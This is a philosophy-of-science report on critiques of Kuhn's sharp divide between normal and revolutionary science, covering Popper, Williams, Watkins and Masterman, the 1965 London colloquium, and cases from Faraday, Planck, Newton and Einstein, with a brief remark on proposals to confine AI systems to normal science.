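# Critiques of the sharp divide between normal and revolutionary science

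## What is the divide between normal and revolutionary science?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, divided scientific work into normal science and revolutionary science. In normal science, researchers take a framework for granted and solve the puzzles it defines. In revolutionary science, which Kuhn also called extraordinary, they question the framework itself and replace it, wholly or in part. Kuhn held that most scientists spend almost all their time on normal science. The book sold a million copies in his lifetime, according to Nye's *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* (2016). Scholars have argued about the division since the book was published.

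Kuhn came to the divide between normal and revolutionary science by comparing how social and natural scientists disagree. At a research centre for the behavioural sciences in 1958–59, he noticed that social scientists argued openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers, physicists, chemists and biologists seldom did, although he doubted that they had firmer answers to such questions. He concluded that the natural scientists had paradigms, which are achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that supply it, for a time, with model problems and solutions. Critics soon complained that he used the word for too many things. To follow his account of how science develops, it is enough to think of a paradigm as an admired piece of work and the way of doing research that grows up around it.

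### From one paradigm to the next

The study of electricity shows how a field gets its first paradigm. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn writes that in the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought the two were equally basic. A third group, interested in conduction, described electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies. Several of them tried to bottle this fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the jar, and that success did the most to persuade electricians to accept it, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians then stopped debating fundamentals and began to build special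 equipment to study narrow, exact questions. On Kuhn's account, an achievement can have this effect if it is novel enough to draw people away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve.

Kuhn describes normal science as puzzle-solving. He divides the work into measuring the facts that the paradigm makes important, bringing theory and observation into closer agreement, and working out what the theory implies where it is still vague. None of this work is trivial. Atwood's machine gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law nearly a century after the *Principia*. Kuhn chose the word "puzzle" because these problems resemble jigsaws and crosswords, in that the solver can assume a solution exists and rules limit how one may reach it. Finding a cure for cancer, however much people want one, may not be a puzzle in this sense, because there may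 be no solution.

The rules matter most when a theory's predictions fail. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory yielded only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. Some proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation. In Kuhn's view, that would have created a new puzzle without solving the old one. In 1750 the French mathematician Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply Newton's law, not in the law itself.

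The moon's perigee was an anomaly, a result that does not fit what the accepted framework leads scientists to expect. Scientists can also find an anomaly without looking for one. In 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen interrupted an ordinary study of cathode rays because a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus glowed when it should not have. After seven weeks of work, he was convinced that he had found a new kind of radiation, the X-ray. Accepted theory did not rule out X-rays, yet Lord Kelvin at first called them a hoax. Kuhn attributes the shock to what X-rays meant for laboratory work. Cathode-ray equipment was common in Europe, so other physicists must have been producing X-rays without knowing it, and they now had to redo some of their finished work.

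Scientists eventually solve most anomalies or put them aside. In the chapter *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn admits that he has no general answer to what makes an anomaly pressing. It may call a fundamental law into question, block something people need (a reliable calendar, in the case that troubled Copernicus), or have gone unsolved for too long. When an anomaly becomes pressing, more and more of the field's leading scientists work on it, each modifying the theory in a slightly different way, until few of them agree about what the paradigm is. Kuhn calls this state a crisis. During one such crisis, a few months before the new quantum mechanics appeared, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a film comedian and had never heard of physics.

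A crisis can end without a revolution if ordinary methods solve the problem after all, or if scientists label it and leave it to a later generation with better tools. Otherwise, a candidate for a new paradigm appears and scientists fight over whether to accept it. They give up the old paradigm only when they have another to replace it, so for Kuhn rejecting one and accepting the other are a single decision. The winners rebuild the field from new fundamentals. They drop a theory that is incompatible with the new one, change their minds about which problems and solutions are legitimate, and come to see the same data differently, after which normal science resumes.

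A scientific revolution can be smaller than the Copernican one. Kuhn says Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism were as revolutionary as Einstein's theories, though for a much smaller group of specialists.

### What a failed test counts against

Kuhn put the contrast most plainly three years later, in a paper he read in London, *Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?* (1970). He was arguing against the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science grows when scientists test their theories severely and discard those that fail. Kuhn replied that "testing" covers two different activities.

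In normal science, a failed test counts against the scientist rather than the accepted theory. Suppose a chemist guesses that an unknown sample contains the salt of a rare earth, and the next experiment shows that it does not. Nobody concludes that anything is wrong with chemistry, since accepted theory supplied the rules for testing the guess. Popper's favourite examples were tests of the theories themselves: Lavoisier's experiments on heating metals in air, the 1919 eclipse expedition that checked Einstein's theory of gravitation, and the 1950s experiments on parity in physics. Kuhn agreed that these experiments tested theories, but objected that such tests are very rare and that either a crisis in the field or the arrival of a competing theory brings them about. He thought Popper had described all of science in terms that fit only its occasional revolutions.

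Kuhn's comparison with astrology explains why this mattered to him. Popper had denied that astrology is a science because astrologers made their forecasts too vague to fail. Kuhn answered that the historical record contains many astrological predictions that failed outright, and that astrologers admitted this but could do nothing about it. An astronomer whose prediction failed could re-examine old observations, make new measurements or adjust the theory, and each of these was a research puzzle. An astrologer faced too many possible sources of error, most of them beyond anyone's control, and learned nothing usable from a particular failure. Kuhn therefore suggested that normal science is probably what distinguishes science from other pursuits, if anything does, although he added that one should not look for a sharp or decisive criterion.

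The two kinds of test are easy to distinguish in principle, but it is less clear what moves a given failure from one kind to the other. Kuhn answers that after gross failure, or repeated failure by the most brilliant people in the field, the group's opinion may change, and what had looked like a personal failure comes to look like a failure of the theory. The experiment can be exactly the same in both cases. The divide therefore depends on the judgement of a community, which can be slow to decide or can split.

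### Four claims in one phrase

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), scholars dispute whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened and what exactly such a revolution would be. This is partly because "sharp divide" can mean several things. This report separates four claims, since a person can hold one and reject the rest. Neither Kuhn nor his critics set them out in this form.

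Kuhn claimed in 1962, with little hedging, that normal and revolutionary change differ in kind, not just in degree. Normal science accumulates, he wrote, while the passage to a new paradigm is "far from a cumulative process", and even a theory with a narrow range is seldom or never just an addition to what scientists already know. Intermediate cases would count against this claim, and historians of chemistry have found something like them. Nye reports that they now see the long century around Lavoisier, one of Kuhn's chief examples, as a time of small and gradual changes in which chemists kept using old practices beside new ones. Slowness alone does not refute Kuhn, who had said that scientists never absorb a new theory overnight, but the survival of old practices is harder for him to explain. He later moved towards an evolutionary account of science, a shift that the Internet Encyclopedia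 of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes as a paradigm shift of his own.

The separate-periods claim is that normal and revolutionary science follow one another and do not run side by side. Kuhn commits himself to it in the London paper, where he says that once a field has become a science, debate about its foundations returns only at moments of crisis. He meant this to apply within a single specialty. One specialty may be in upheaval while its neighbours carry on undisturbed, so both kinds of work can go on in science at the same time. In the preface to his book, he also conceded that two paradigms can occasionally coexist peacefully even within a specialty. Someone could reject the separate-periods claim and still think the two activities are utterly different.

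The joint-change claim is that theory, experiment and instruments change together in a revolution. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, attributes this view to Kuhn's generation as a whole. Kuhn's definition of a paradigm encourages it, because he described a paradigm as an example of scientific practice that includes law, theory, application and instrumentation together. His cases fit the claim less well. The discovery of X-rays forced physicists to rethink their apparatus at once, but by his own account it played no part in any obvious upheaval of theory for at least ten years. He also claimed only that a new paradigm changes many of a field's methods and applications.

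The last claim, recognisability, is that one can tell whether work is normal or revolutionary while it is being done. Kuhn did not assert this, and much of what he wrote points against it. Every theory faces results that do not fit, and whether such a result is a puzzle or evidence against the theory depends on who is looking. Priestley collected oxygen before Lavoisier and took it for ordinary air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly released. He thought he had solved a puzzle within the existing chemistry, while Lavoisier saw evidence against that chemistry. Kuhn says in *The Response to Crisis* that there is "no such sharp dividing line" between puzzle and counterexample, and that a crisis does not create one.

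Copernicus, Einstein and Pauli said openly that their framework had broken down, but Kuhn calls such explicit recognition extremely rare. Lavoisier recorded his doubts in a sealed note, which he deposited with the French Academy before anyone could see the full extent of the crisis in his field. Röntgen was doing normal science until he saw the screen light up. An observer in either laboratory would have had little evidence of whether the work was normal or revolutionary.

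Historians can accept this because they classify episodes after they are over. But a rule for funding one kind of research or forbidding the other has to be applied before the outcome is known. Such a rule requires telling the two kinds apart in advance, and of the four claims, this is the only one Kuhn never made.

### The London symposium of 1965

The first concerted attack on the divide came on 13 July 1965 at Bedford College in Regent's Park, London, during a week-long international colloquium in the philosophy of science. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, records it. The organisers had planned on three main speakers: Kuhn, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics and science who was also the colloquium's secretary. Feyerabend's and Lakatos's contributions arrived only after the event, so John Watkins, a philosopher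 and fellow organiser, replied to Kuhn at short notice. Kuhn criticised Popper's philosophy while Popper was in the chair, with a paper he had first prepared for a volume about Popper. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, the historian L. Pearce Williams and Margaret Masterman, who worked on language and computing, joined the discussion, as did Popper.

The editors call the printed volume "a rational reconstruction and expansion rather than a faithful report". Kuhn's opening paper appears essentially as he read it, and Watkins, Toulmin, Williams and Popper amended theirs slightly. Masterman finished hers in 1966. Lakatos and Feyerabend finished their papers only in 1969, the year Kuhn finished his closing reply.

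The four critics whose papers are close to what they said in person were answering the 1962 book and the paper they had just heard. Kuhn wrote his reply four years later, in the same year as the postscript he added to *Structure*, so where the reply differs from the book, he may have been either explaining his original view or changing it.

The question now arises for AI as well. Some people propose making AI systems safer by confining them to normal science, and enforcing that limit requires a way to tell whether a piece of research is normal or revolutionary.

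## Are there gradations between the normal scientist and the revolutionary?

Popper answered Kuhn in London with a short paper, *Normal Science and its Dangers*, which Lakatos and Musgrave published. He conceded that normal science exists, that historians must take account of it, and that he had been only dimly aware of it until Kuhn pointed it out. But he denied that it is the norm in science, and he thought the distinction between normal and revolutionary science was not quite as sharp as Kuhn made it.

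Popper makes a factual claim and a moral one about Kuhn's normal scientist. The factual claim is that few, if any, of the scientists whom history records fit Kuhn's description, and that "many gradations" lie between the normal scientist and the extraordinary one. The moral claim is that scientists who do fit it are to be pitied and are a danger to science, even to civilisation. Neither claim supports the other, since normal science could be harmful or useful whether it is common or rare. Yet Popper combines them in one argument. He reasons that many great scientists must have been normal on Kuhn's account, that he does not feel sorry for them, and that Kuhn's account therefore cannot be quite right.

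### Popper's cases

Popper described the normal scientist as someone who accepts the ruling dogma, does not want to challenge it, and takes up a revolutionary theory only once nearly everybody else has. Charles Darwin was hardly a revolutionary before he published *The Origin of Species*, and his account of the voyage of the *Beagle* shows no conscious wish to overturn anything. Yet Popper found the account full of new and fundamental problems, and of competing conjectures about how to solve them. So a scientist can be curious without challenging the foundations of a field. The example is weaker against Kuhn, who classed the study of heredity and evolutionary descent before the mid-nineteenth century as a "proto-science", a field that produces testable conclusions but does not yet make steady progress within an agreed framework. On that classification, the young Darwin could not have been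 a normal scientist, because his field had no agreed framework.

Popper used descriptive botany, which seems far from revolutionary science, as an example of gradation. He pointed out that a botanist describing plants soon has to ask why a species grows where it does, how to tell a species from a sub-species, or why some strains resist a disease. Those questions call for experiments, which lead to plant physiology, and the stages merge almost imperceptibly. But this gradation runs from description to theory, and a botanist could go through every stage without replacing any framework. Kuhn had never said that normal science only describes. Popper partly recognized the difficulty, since he added that what Kuhn called a puzzle might be what he himself called a problem.

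The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann is a better example of a scientist who was clearly neither a conformist nor the founder of a new framework. Popper ranked him among the greatest scientists, although Boltzmann largely followed Maxwell and started no major revolution. He also fought against a fashion that ruled physics on the European continent but had few adherents in England.

Even so, Popper was grading scientists, while Kuhn's claim of a difference in kind is about changes in science. Because a scientist can do both kinds of work over a career, scientists could range smoothly from normal to revolutionary even if each piece of work was plainly one or the other. To refute Kuhn's claim, Popper would have had to show that a particular change replaced part of a framework and extended the rest, and he did not analyse Boltzmann's physics in that way.

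Popper's most damaging example against the claim that normal and revolutionary science occupy separate periods is the theory of matter. He allowed that Kuhn's scheme of one ruling theory at a time, with occasional revolutions, fits astronomy fairly well, but he thought it did not fit this case. At least three kinds of theory had competed since antiquity: theories that matter is continuous, theories that it consists of atoms, and theories that try to combine the two. For a time, the physicist Ernst Mach also held that matter is a metaphysical notion and that physics can have no theory of its structure. According to Popper, the supporters of the rival theories had argued with one another constantly and fruitfully. If he was right, debate about foundations never stopped, and the claim of separate periods fails for one of the oldest questions in physics.

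Kuhn accepted this history but denied that it was the history of a single science. He replied that no community of specialists had the theory of matter as its subject until the twentieth century. Scientists used theories of matter as tools, and different specialties could choose different ones while each carried on with its own normal science. For example, chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared rules from Dalton's atomic theory about the proportions in which substances combine, but they disagreed about whether atoms exist.

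The reply is persuasive for chemistry, but it narrows Kuhn's idea of a framework from a picture of the world to a set of working methods that people with opposed pictures can share. The disagreement was also partly verbal, because Popper said that he was using "paradigm" for a research programme that some scientists want everyone to accept. Several such programmes can exist at once. Feyerabend and Lakatos would go further than Popper and treat competition between theories as the ordinary condition of science.

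Arguments from historical examples face a dilemma that Tsou's *The Ambiguous Legacy of Kuhn's Structure for Normative Philosophy of Science* takes from the philosopher Pitt. If an author picks episodes because they fit a theory, the choice may be biased, but if the author picks them at random, nobody knows how many are enough. Tsou applies this to Kuhn, who relied mainly on the Copernican, chemical and Einsteinian revolutions.

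The problem of selective examples also affects Popper, but it weakens only one of his claims. He needed only one good example to show that intermediate cases exist, so it does not matter that he picked Boltzmann. But his evidence is poor on how common normal science is, because he looked at scientists famous enough for history to record, whereas Kuhn was talking about what most scientists do most of the time.

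### Faraday's papers and Faraday's diary

The historian L. Pearce Williams thought that neither Popper nor Kuhn had the evidence he needed. In *Normal Science, Scientific Revolutions and the History of Science* (1970), he asked how anyone knows whether most scientific activity aims at refutation or at solving problems. Sociologists could study this but had not yet done so, and he thought historians did not know enough for philosophers to build a theory on their work.

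Williams found from Michael Faraday's diary, manuscript notes and letters that Faraday was testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force from 1821 on. Yet Faraday's electrical researches of the 1830s look like perfect normal science. They begin with his discovery in 1831 of electromagnetic induction, the production of an electric current by a changing magnetic field, and each published step seems to follow from the one before. So his older biographers portrayed him as a master experimentalist who never had a theoretical idea.

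This is strong evidence against the recognisability claim, because writers who had all the published papers and decades of hindsight still misjudged what Faraday was doing. It does not show that the divide itself is blurred, since Williams relies on the distinction when he asks how many scientists who look normal in print are revolutionaries at heart. Kuhn should be more troubled that a single programme of experiments was apparently both normal and revolutionary, solving puzzles for its readers while Faraday used it to probe the foundations.

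Williams then raised a difficulty for Popper's side. Between 1870 and 1900, spectroscopists mapped the spectra of the elements, the patterns of light that identify each one, with increasing precision. They refuted very little, yet nobody would deny that Ångström, a pioneer of such measurements, was a scientist. Thirty years of this work is good evidence that a whole field can do respectable science without trying to overturn anything.

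Flonta reports in *O controversă filosofică tipică?* that in 1974 Popper again granted that normal science is real, but called it relatively new and accused Kuhn of projecting it back onto the whole history of science. The spectroscopists' work suggests that normal science began at least a century before that reply. Popper's later position also weakens his own examples of Darwin and Boltzmann, since they cannot show how common normal science has become since their time.

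Williams's last example is Max Planck, whose work on heat radiation began quantum theory. He called Planck one of the most successful problem solvers in the history of science and also the most reluctant revolutionary of all time. As with Darwin, Planck's intentions were a poor guide to the effect of his work, so classifying the research by those intentions would have been wrong.

Popper found the idea of turning to sociology, psychology or history to learn about the aims of science surprising and disappointing, and he asked whether one should consult the "normal" sociologist or the "extraordinary" one. That is a fair question for anyone who hopes sociologists will define good science. But Popper had also made a claim about how common normal science is, and only historical or sociological evidence could settle that claim.

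### The myth of the framework

Popper believed that the dispute about history rested on a dispute about logic. On his reading, Kuhn held that scientists can argue rationally only if they already agree on fundamentals. If that were true, a change of fundamentals would differ in kind from any change within a framework, and would be more like a religious conversion than a conclusion reached by argument. Popper called the premise the myth of the framework. He later defined it, in a 1976 essay that Patton examines in *From Popper to Standpoint Theory*, as the belief that people cannot have a rational and fruitful discussion unless they share basic assumptions, or at least agree on some for the purpose of the discussion.

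Popper admitted that people are always prisoners of their theories, expectations and language, but only in a "Pickwickian" (non-literal) sense, because they can break out whenever they try. They will then be in another, roomier framework, which they can also break out of. Even languages as different as English and Hopi can be translated, and many Hopi speakers have mastered English. Popper thought that the myth exaggerates a real difficulty into an impossibility.

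His scientific example was the step from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, which he denied was an irrational leap. He noted that the theories have points of contact, among them Poisson's equation. In Newton's theory this equation relates the gravitational potential Φ to the density of matter ρ:

∇²Φ = 4πGρ

Here G is the gravitational constant, and ∇²Φ measures how the potential at a point compares with the potential around it. Einstein's equations reduce to this one where gravity is weak and matter moves slowly. A physicist can therefore use Einstein's theory to calculate how inaccurate Newton's will be. Popper summarized Newton's theory as an excellent approximation, except for planets or comets on markedly elongated orbits.

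Kuhn had already replied to this kind of argument in *Structure*. Words such as "mass" change meaning between the two theories, so in his view what one derives from Einstein's theory is not really Newton's. Tsou cites the philosopher Hasok Chang's rejoinder that theoretical terms often change meaning when scientists revise a theory. This may help Popper more than the approximation does, because if small revisions also shift meanings, a shift in meaning alone cannot distinguish revolutions as a separate kind of change. Tsou adds that scientists and engineers still use Newton's mechanics within its proper range, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Einstein's theory simply replaced it.

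In his reply to Popper, Kuhn said that communication between frameworks is partial and never fails completely, and that people can improve it with patience. But he did not accept that anyone can leave a framework at will. If they could, he argued, his critics would have entered his easily, and he thought their papers showed how badly they had failed. This is weak evidence, because Kuhn admitted in the same reply that his book had treated paradigms in a badly confused way, so his critics may have failed because the text was unclear.

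Patton offers a better argument for a position between the two. Even if nobody can translate one framework's statements into another's, people who work in different frameworks can still argue. A person can learn the other framework from the inside, as Kuhn did when he came to understand what Aristotle meant by motion, and then see why its adherents believe what they do. The mathematicians Brouwer and Hilbert disagreed even about the rules of logic, yet each could give reasons for his choice. If Patton is right, Popper was wrong to find irrationalism in Kuhn, but we also cannot recognise a revolution by the absence of rational argument. A revolution would still differ from normal science because people would have to learn the other framework before they could argue.

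### Is normal science a danger?

Popper traced the danger to education. He wrote that the normal scientist has had bad teachers, who taught dogmatically and left the student with a technique but no habit of asking why it works. He remembered a conversation from about 1933 with his friend Philipp Frank, who complained that most of his engineering students only wanted to "know the facts" and were uneasy with hypotheses that were not generally accepted. Popper saw the same attitude in people trained as scientists and feared that it would become normal.

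The complaint depends partly on what "puzzle" means. Popper took it to mean a routine problem, solved by applying what one has learned. Flonta argues that Popper misread Kuhn, whose puzzles can take imagination and great perseverance to solve. Kuhn denied that such puzzles resemble the problems of applied science and engineering.

Kuhn's main reply was that science cannot consist of revolutions alone, because scientists must have a framework, live with it and explore it before they can break it. He concluded that "revolutions in permanence", a phrase he attributed to Popper, could no more describe something real than "square circle" could. The argument is sound, but Popper had denied little of what it proves. Popper had opened his paper by quoting his own 1934 book, which said that a scientist starts from an existing structure of doctrines. Kuhn's argument shows that some research must go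 on inside frameworks, but it does not show that such research must last for decades or that the people who do it should refrain from criticism.

Kuhn recognised that permanent revolution might still be an ideal worth aiming at, and he narrowed the dispute to research strategy. Popper wanted scientists to criticise and invent alternatives at all times, whereas Kuhn wanted them to save this for special occasions. Kuhn meant his advice only for mature sciences, and he thought Popper's strategy was the best available in philosophy, the arts and the proto-sciences.

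By Kuhn's account, a field matures when it has a theory that meets four conditions:

- It yields concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena.
- For some interesting class of those phenomena, the predictions succeed consistently.
- The theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is hard enough to demand, at times, the highest talent.

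Kuhn argued that once scientists have such a theory, they can stop debating it and study nature in far greater detail. This closer study eventually exposes where the theory fails, so they learn when and where criticism will be useful. Kuhn shared the physicist David Bohm's discontent with standard quantum theory, but he thought that nobody was likely to resolve its paradoxes without first relating them to a concrete technical puzzle in current physics. He therefore considered Bohm's exclusive attention to the paradoxes almost certain to fail.

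Popper said he had always seen a need for "some dogmatism", because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never discover how strong their theories are. Kuhn then judged that "there is not a great deal to choose between us."

Kuhn's defence even requires gradations among scientists. He wrote that they should differ in how much anomaly they will tolerate before they look for another theory. If they all gave up at the same point, nobody would be left to show that the old theory could explain the anomaly after all, as it usually can. But some have to give up for a new theory to appear. Popper had offered the range between conformists and rebels as an objection to Kuhn's types, but Kuhn thought that a scientific community needs such a range to spread the risk of choosing the wrong theory.

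Several later philosophers have defended normal science against Popper. Mayo (1996) found it far more critical than Popper feared. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) fairly criticizes Popper's paper for ignoring Kuhn's arguments that science cannot progress without normal science.

The fullest recent defence is Schindler's *Normal Science* (2024), which argues that scientists can work within a paradigm without unquestioning faith in it. They keep it because it has succeeded and nothing better is available, and they set some anomalies aside because every theory has them. Schindler is responding to a common view that normal scientists are dogmatic but not irrational, because nobody would give years to a puzzle without such faith. His example is Copernicus's system, which implied that the stars should appear to shift slightly as the earth moves. Nobody observed the shift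 until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published. Astronomers were still keen to find it, and Schindler doubts that dogmatists would have looked for it.

Schindler also defends Kuhn's choice of words, pointing out that Kuhn never calls normal science dogmatic in *Structure* and that he took part in the London colloquium only on condition that the organisers removed the word "Dogma" from the title of his session. But in 1961 Kuhn had given a paper called *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*, and in the paper that Popper was answering he wrote that a field becomes a science when it abandons critical discourse. Schindler attributes that remark to Kuhn's wish to draw a contrast with Popper. Even if he is right, Popper had good reason to take it at face value.

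Popper's charge is strongest for the training of students, since Schindler agrees that Kuhn described students as accepting theories on the authority of teacher and textbook. *Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education* (2024) argues that science teaching can be made less dogmatic.

If Schindler is right about working scientists, the start of a revolution is harder to locate. Scientists who keep a framework because the evidence favours it have weaker reasons to keep it as anomalies accumulate and rivals improve. Both can happen gradually, so confidence in the old framework can decline gradually too, even if replacing it is a different kind of change from the work that came before.

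## Could a new theory ever emerge from normal science as Kuhn described it?

Scientists sometimes replace a framework they have taken for granted, and Kuhn has to explain how. Watkins (1970), in *Against ‘Normal Science’*, argued that Kuhn cannot. Like Popper, Watkins thought that the history of the theory of matter did not fit Kuhn's pattern of long normal periods and short revolutions. But he based his argument on the first scientist to adopt a new paradigm, who in his view could not have arrived at it in the way Kuhn allowed.

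### Watkins's argument

Watkins gave names to the theses he attributed to Kuhn. His argument runs as follows:

1. Paradigm-Monopoly: while scientists work under one paradigm, they cannot seriously consider a rival.
2. No-Interregnum: scientists spend little or no time without a paradigm, because they give one up only to embrace another.
3. Incompatibility: a new paradigm contradicts the one it replaces.
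4. Gestalt-Switch: therefore a scientist changes paradigms quickly and all at once, as a viewer does when a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit.
5. For the scientist who invents the new paradigm, changing to it and inventing it are the same event.
6. Instant-Paradigm: therefore the inventor puts the new paradigm together quickly and all at once.
7. Nobody invents a paradigm that way.
8. Therefore Paradigm-Monopoly, No-Interregnum or Incompatibility is false.

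Watkins had some reason to attribute the Instant-Paradigm thesis to Kuhn. In *Structure*, Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm, or a hint good enough to work out later, emerges all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night, in the mind of someone deep in a crisis. In London he added that scientists invent theories "in one piece". The London remark is weaker evidence than Watkins supposed, because Kuhn was denying that scientists build theories from facts by rules of induction. A scientist who imagines a theory rather than inferring it from data could still need years to do so.

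Watkins found the Instant-Paradigm thesis barely credible as psychology. He reasoned that because the inventor of a new theory has to turn against a well-developed one that has dominated his thinking, the new theory must be large and definite enough from the start for its promise to be fairly obvious. He doubted that even a genius could produce so much in one night.

Watkins therefore had to reject one of the three premises. He kept Incompatibility because it matches Popper's requirement that a bold new theory contradict its predecessor's predictions somewhere, preferably where the older theory has passed its tests, so that an experiment can decide between them. Kuhn had also called successive paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, and Watkins thought this was hard to reconcile with calling them incompatible. Someone who believes that Genesis and geology belong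 to different universes of discourse has no reason to think that they contradict each other. But Copernicus's astronomy did contradict Ptolemy's, and astronomers could test one against the other by looking for a shift in the stars' apparent positions. Watkins therefore rejected incommensurability.

He rejected both Paradigm-Monopoly and No-Interregnum, which together imply that exactly one paradigm dominates a scientist's thinking at any time. If a new theory takes years to develop, someone must spend those years either thinking about a rival to the accepted theory or working without an accepted theory. Rejecting either premise would have been enough to allow for this.

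Watkins concluded that the scientific community is not a closed society that has abandoned criticism. The case of the inventor is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because one heretic can work for years in a profession where almost no one else challenges the framework.

### How long does it take to invent a theory?

Watkins's historical counterexample was the inverse-square law, by which the gravitational attraction between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. He took the example from Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who also did groundbreaking historical work on medieval science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*. Duhem had traced forerunners of the law back through Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle, who thought that heavy things naturally move towards the earth's centre. Duhem offered this history as proof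 that no human mind is powerful enough to create a whole physical theory all at once.

Duhem's history is not neutral evidence. Baigrie, in *A Reappraisal of Duhem's Conception of Scientific Progress*, writes that Duhem portrayed the history of science as a "progressive evolution" towards a true description of nature, so he expected to find precursors of later theories. Watkins himself noted that the philosopher Joseph Agassi had attacked this way of writing history. The example also doesn't support Watkins's argument, which is about a single mind. Even if many people work on an idea over two thousand years, the last of them may still assemble a theory from it quickly.

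Newton's own work is better evidence. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the sun:

T² = kr³

A body that moves steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at a rate a:

a = 4π²r/T²

Substituting Kepler's law for T² gives:

a = 4π²/(kr²)

The acceleration is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Newton had this relation in a manuscript that Watkins dates to 1669, eighteen years before the *Principia*. He was then calculating the planets' tendency to recede from the sun and did not yet have a theory of universal gravitation.

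Universal gravitation then corrects the law from which Newton had started. A planet of mass m also pulls on the sun, whose mass is M, so that:

T² = 4π²r³/G(M + m)

In Newton's theory, the ratio of T² to r³ differs slightly from planet to planet. For Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, the correction is about 0.1 per cent. Duhem had pointed out that Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws, yet Newton had reached it partly by reasoning from them. Watkins's derivation of the Gestalt-Switch thesis therefore has a gap, because two theories can contradict each other and still be linked by a series of intermediate theories, each a small change from the one before. A scientist could hold exactly one theory at a time and still move gradually from the first to the last.

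Einstein took such steps on the way to general relativity, and his notebooks and letters record them in detail. By 1907 he knew that Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly across any distance, conflicted with his own special theory of relativity. That year he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. He later recalled that the idea came to him suddenly, and he took it to mean that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. In 1911 he used it to calculate how far the sun bends starlight, and got about half the value he reached later.

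In 1912 Einstein began to work with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann on a theory in which gravity is a curvature of space and time. They considered equations close to the final ones but set them aside, partly because Einstein wrongly believed that they did not reduce to Newton's where gravity is weak. In 1913 they published a different theory, whose equations held only in a restricted class of coordinate systems. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the 1913 theory accounted for only 18 of them. Einstein still defended it for about two years. He abandoned it in the autumn of 1915 and presented the final equations on 25 November, a week after obtaining the full 43 arcseconds.

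If a paradigm is a finished theory, the Instant-Paradigm thesis is false in Einstein's case, because he took eight years to complete general relativity and spent two of them defending the wrong equations. But Kuhn had allowed that only a hint of the new paradigm might come suddenly, and Einstein's thought of 1907 fits that description well.

The case counts more against the premises. Einstein went for years without a satisfactory theory of gravity, the kind of gap between paradigms that Kuhn had supposedly ruled out. Throughout, he also used Newton's theory to check his attempts to replace it. A defender of Kuhn could reply that special relativity served as Einstein's paradigm in the meantime. But then Einstein had a new paradigm for motion and none for gravity, and it is unclear what it would mean for one paradigm to dominate his thinking.

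### From adopting a theory to inventing one

Watkins blamed Paradigm-Monopoly, No-Interregnum or Incompatibility for the false conclusion. The fault could also lie in step 5, the weakest step in the argument, where he treats inventing the new paradigm and changing to it as the same event. When Kuhn wrote that the change cannot happen a step at a time, he was describing the passage between competing paradigms that already exist. He thought that how someone invents a paradigm was a question more for psychologists than for historians.

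Scientists can also adopt an idea before or after inventing a theory based on it. Einstein committed himself to the equivalence of gravity and acceleration long before he had a full theory. Planck, whom Williams describes as a reluctant revolutionary, introduced the quantum in 1900 but for years resisted the break with classical physics that others saw in it.

Planck's case suggests how a new theory could come out of normal science even if Paradigm-Monopoly were true. A scientist who cannot seriously consider alternatives to the accepted theory can still solve a puzzle in a way that later turns out to be the start of a rival theory.

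Kuhn (1970), in *Reflections on my Critics*, told the story of Niels Bohr's atom in much this way. Bohr had set out to improve the approximations in a paper by C. G. Darwin on the energy charged particles lose passing through matter. To his surprise, he found that Rutherford's model of the atom was mechanically unstable, and that an ad hoc device like Planck's would stabilise it. He began trying to explain the light that atoms emit only later, when he tried to reconcile his model with one by J. W. Nicholson and met Balmer's formula for the spectrum of hydrogen. In Kuhn's view, an ordinary puzzle had led Bohr to a revolution, but in stages, which Watkins could fairly claim as evidence against the Instant-Paradigm thesis. Kuhn also thought that Bohr could not have stabilised the atom as he did without knowing of the crisis that Planck's work had brought into physics.

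Masterman, in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited, accused Watkins of grossly distorting Kuhn. She objected to the Instant-Paradigm thesis, to Watkins's picture of scientists as a closed society with occasional nervous breakdowns, and to his suggestion that Kuhn saw science as the scientist's religion. Watkins had compared normal science to the work of a theologian who is certain that the Bible contains no inconsistencies and tries to reconcile two passages that seem to conflict. He had admitted to "a certain conscious unfairness", but Masterman did not say which of his premises Kuhn would reject. The comparison with theology also had a basis in *Structure*, where Kuhn wrote of conversion and faith and called scientific education narrower than any other except perhaps that in orthodox theology. Kuhn complained of distortion too, chiefly because Watkins had portrayed him as disliking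 revolutions.

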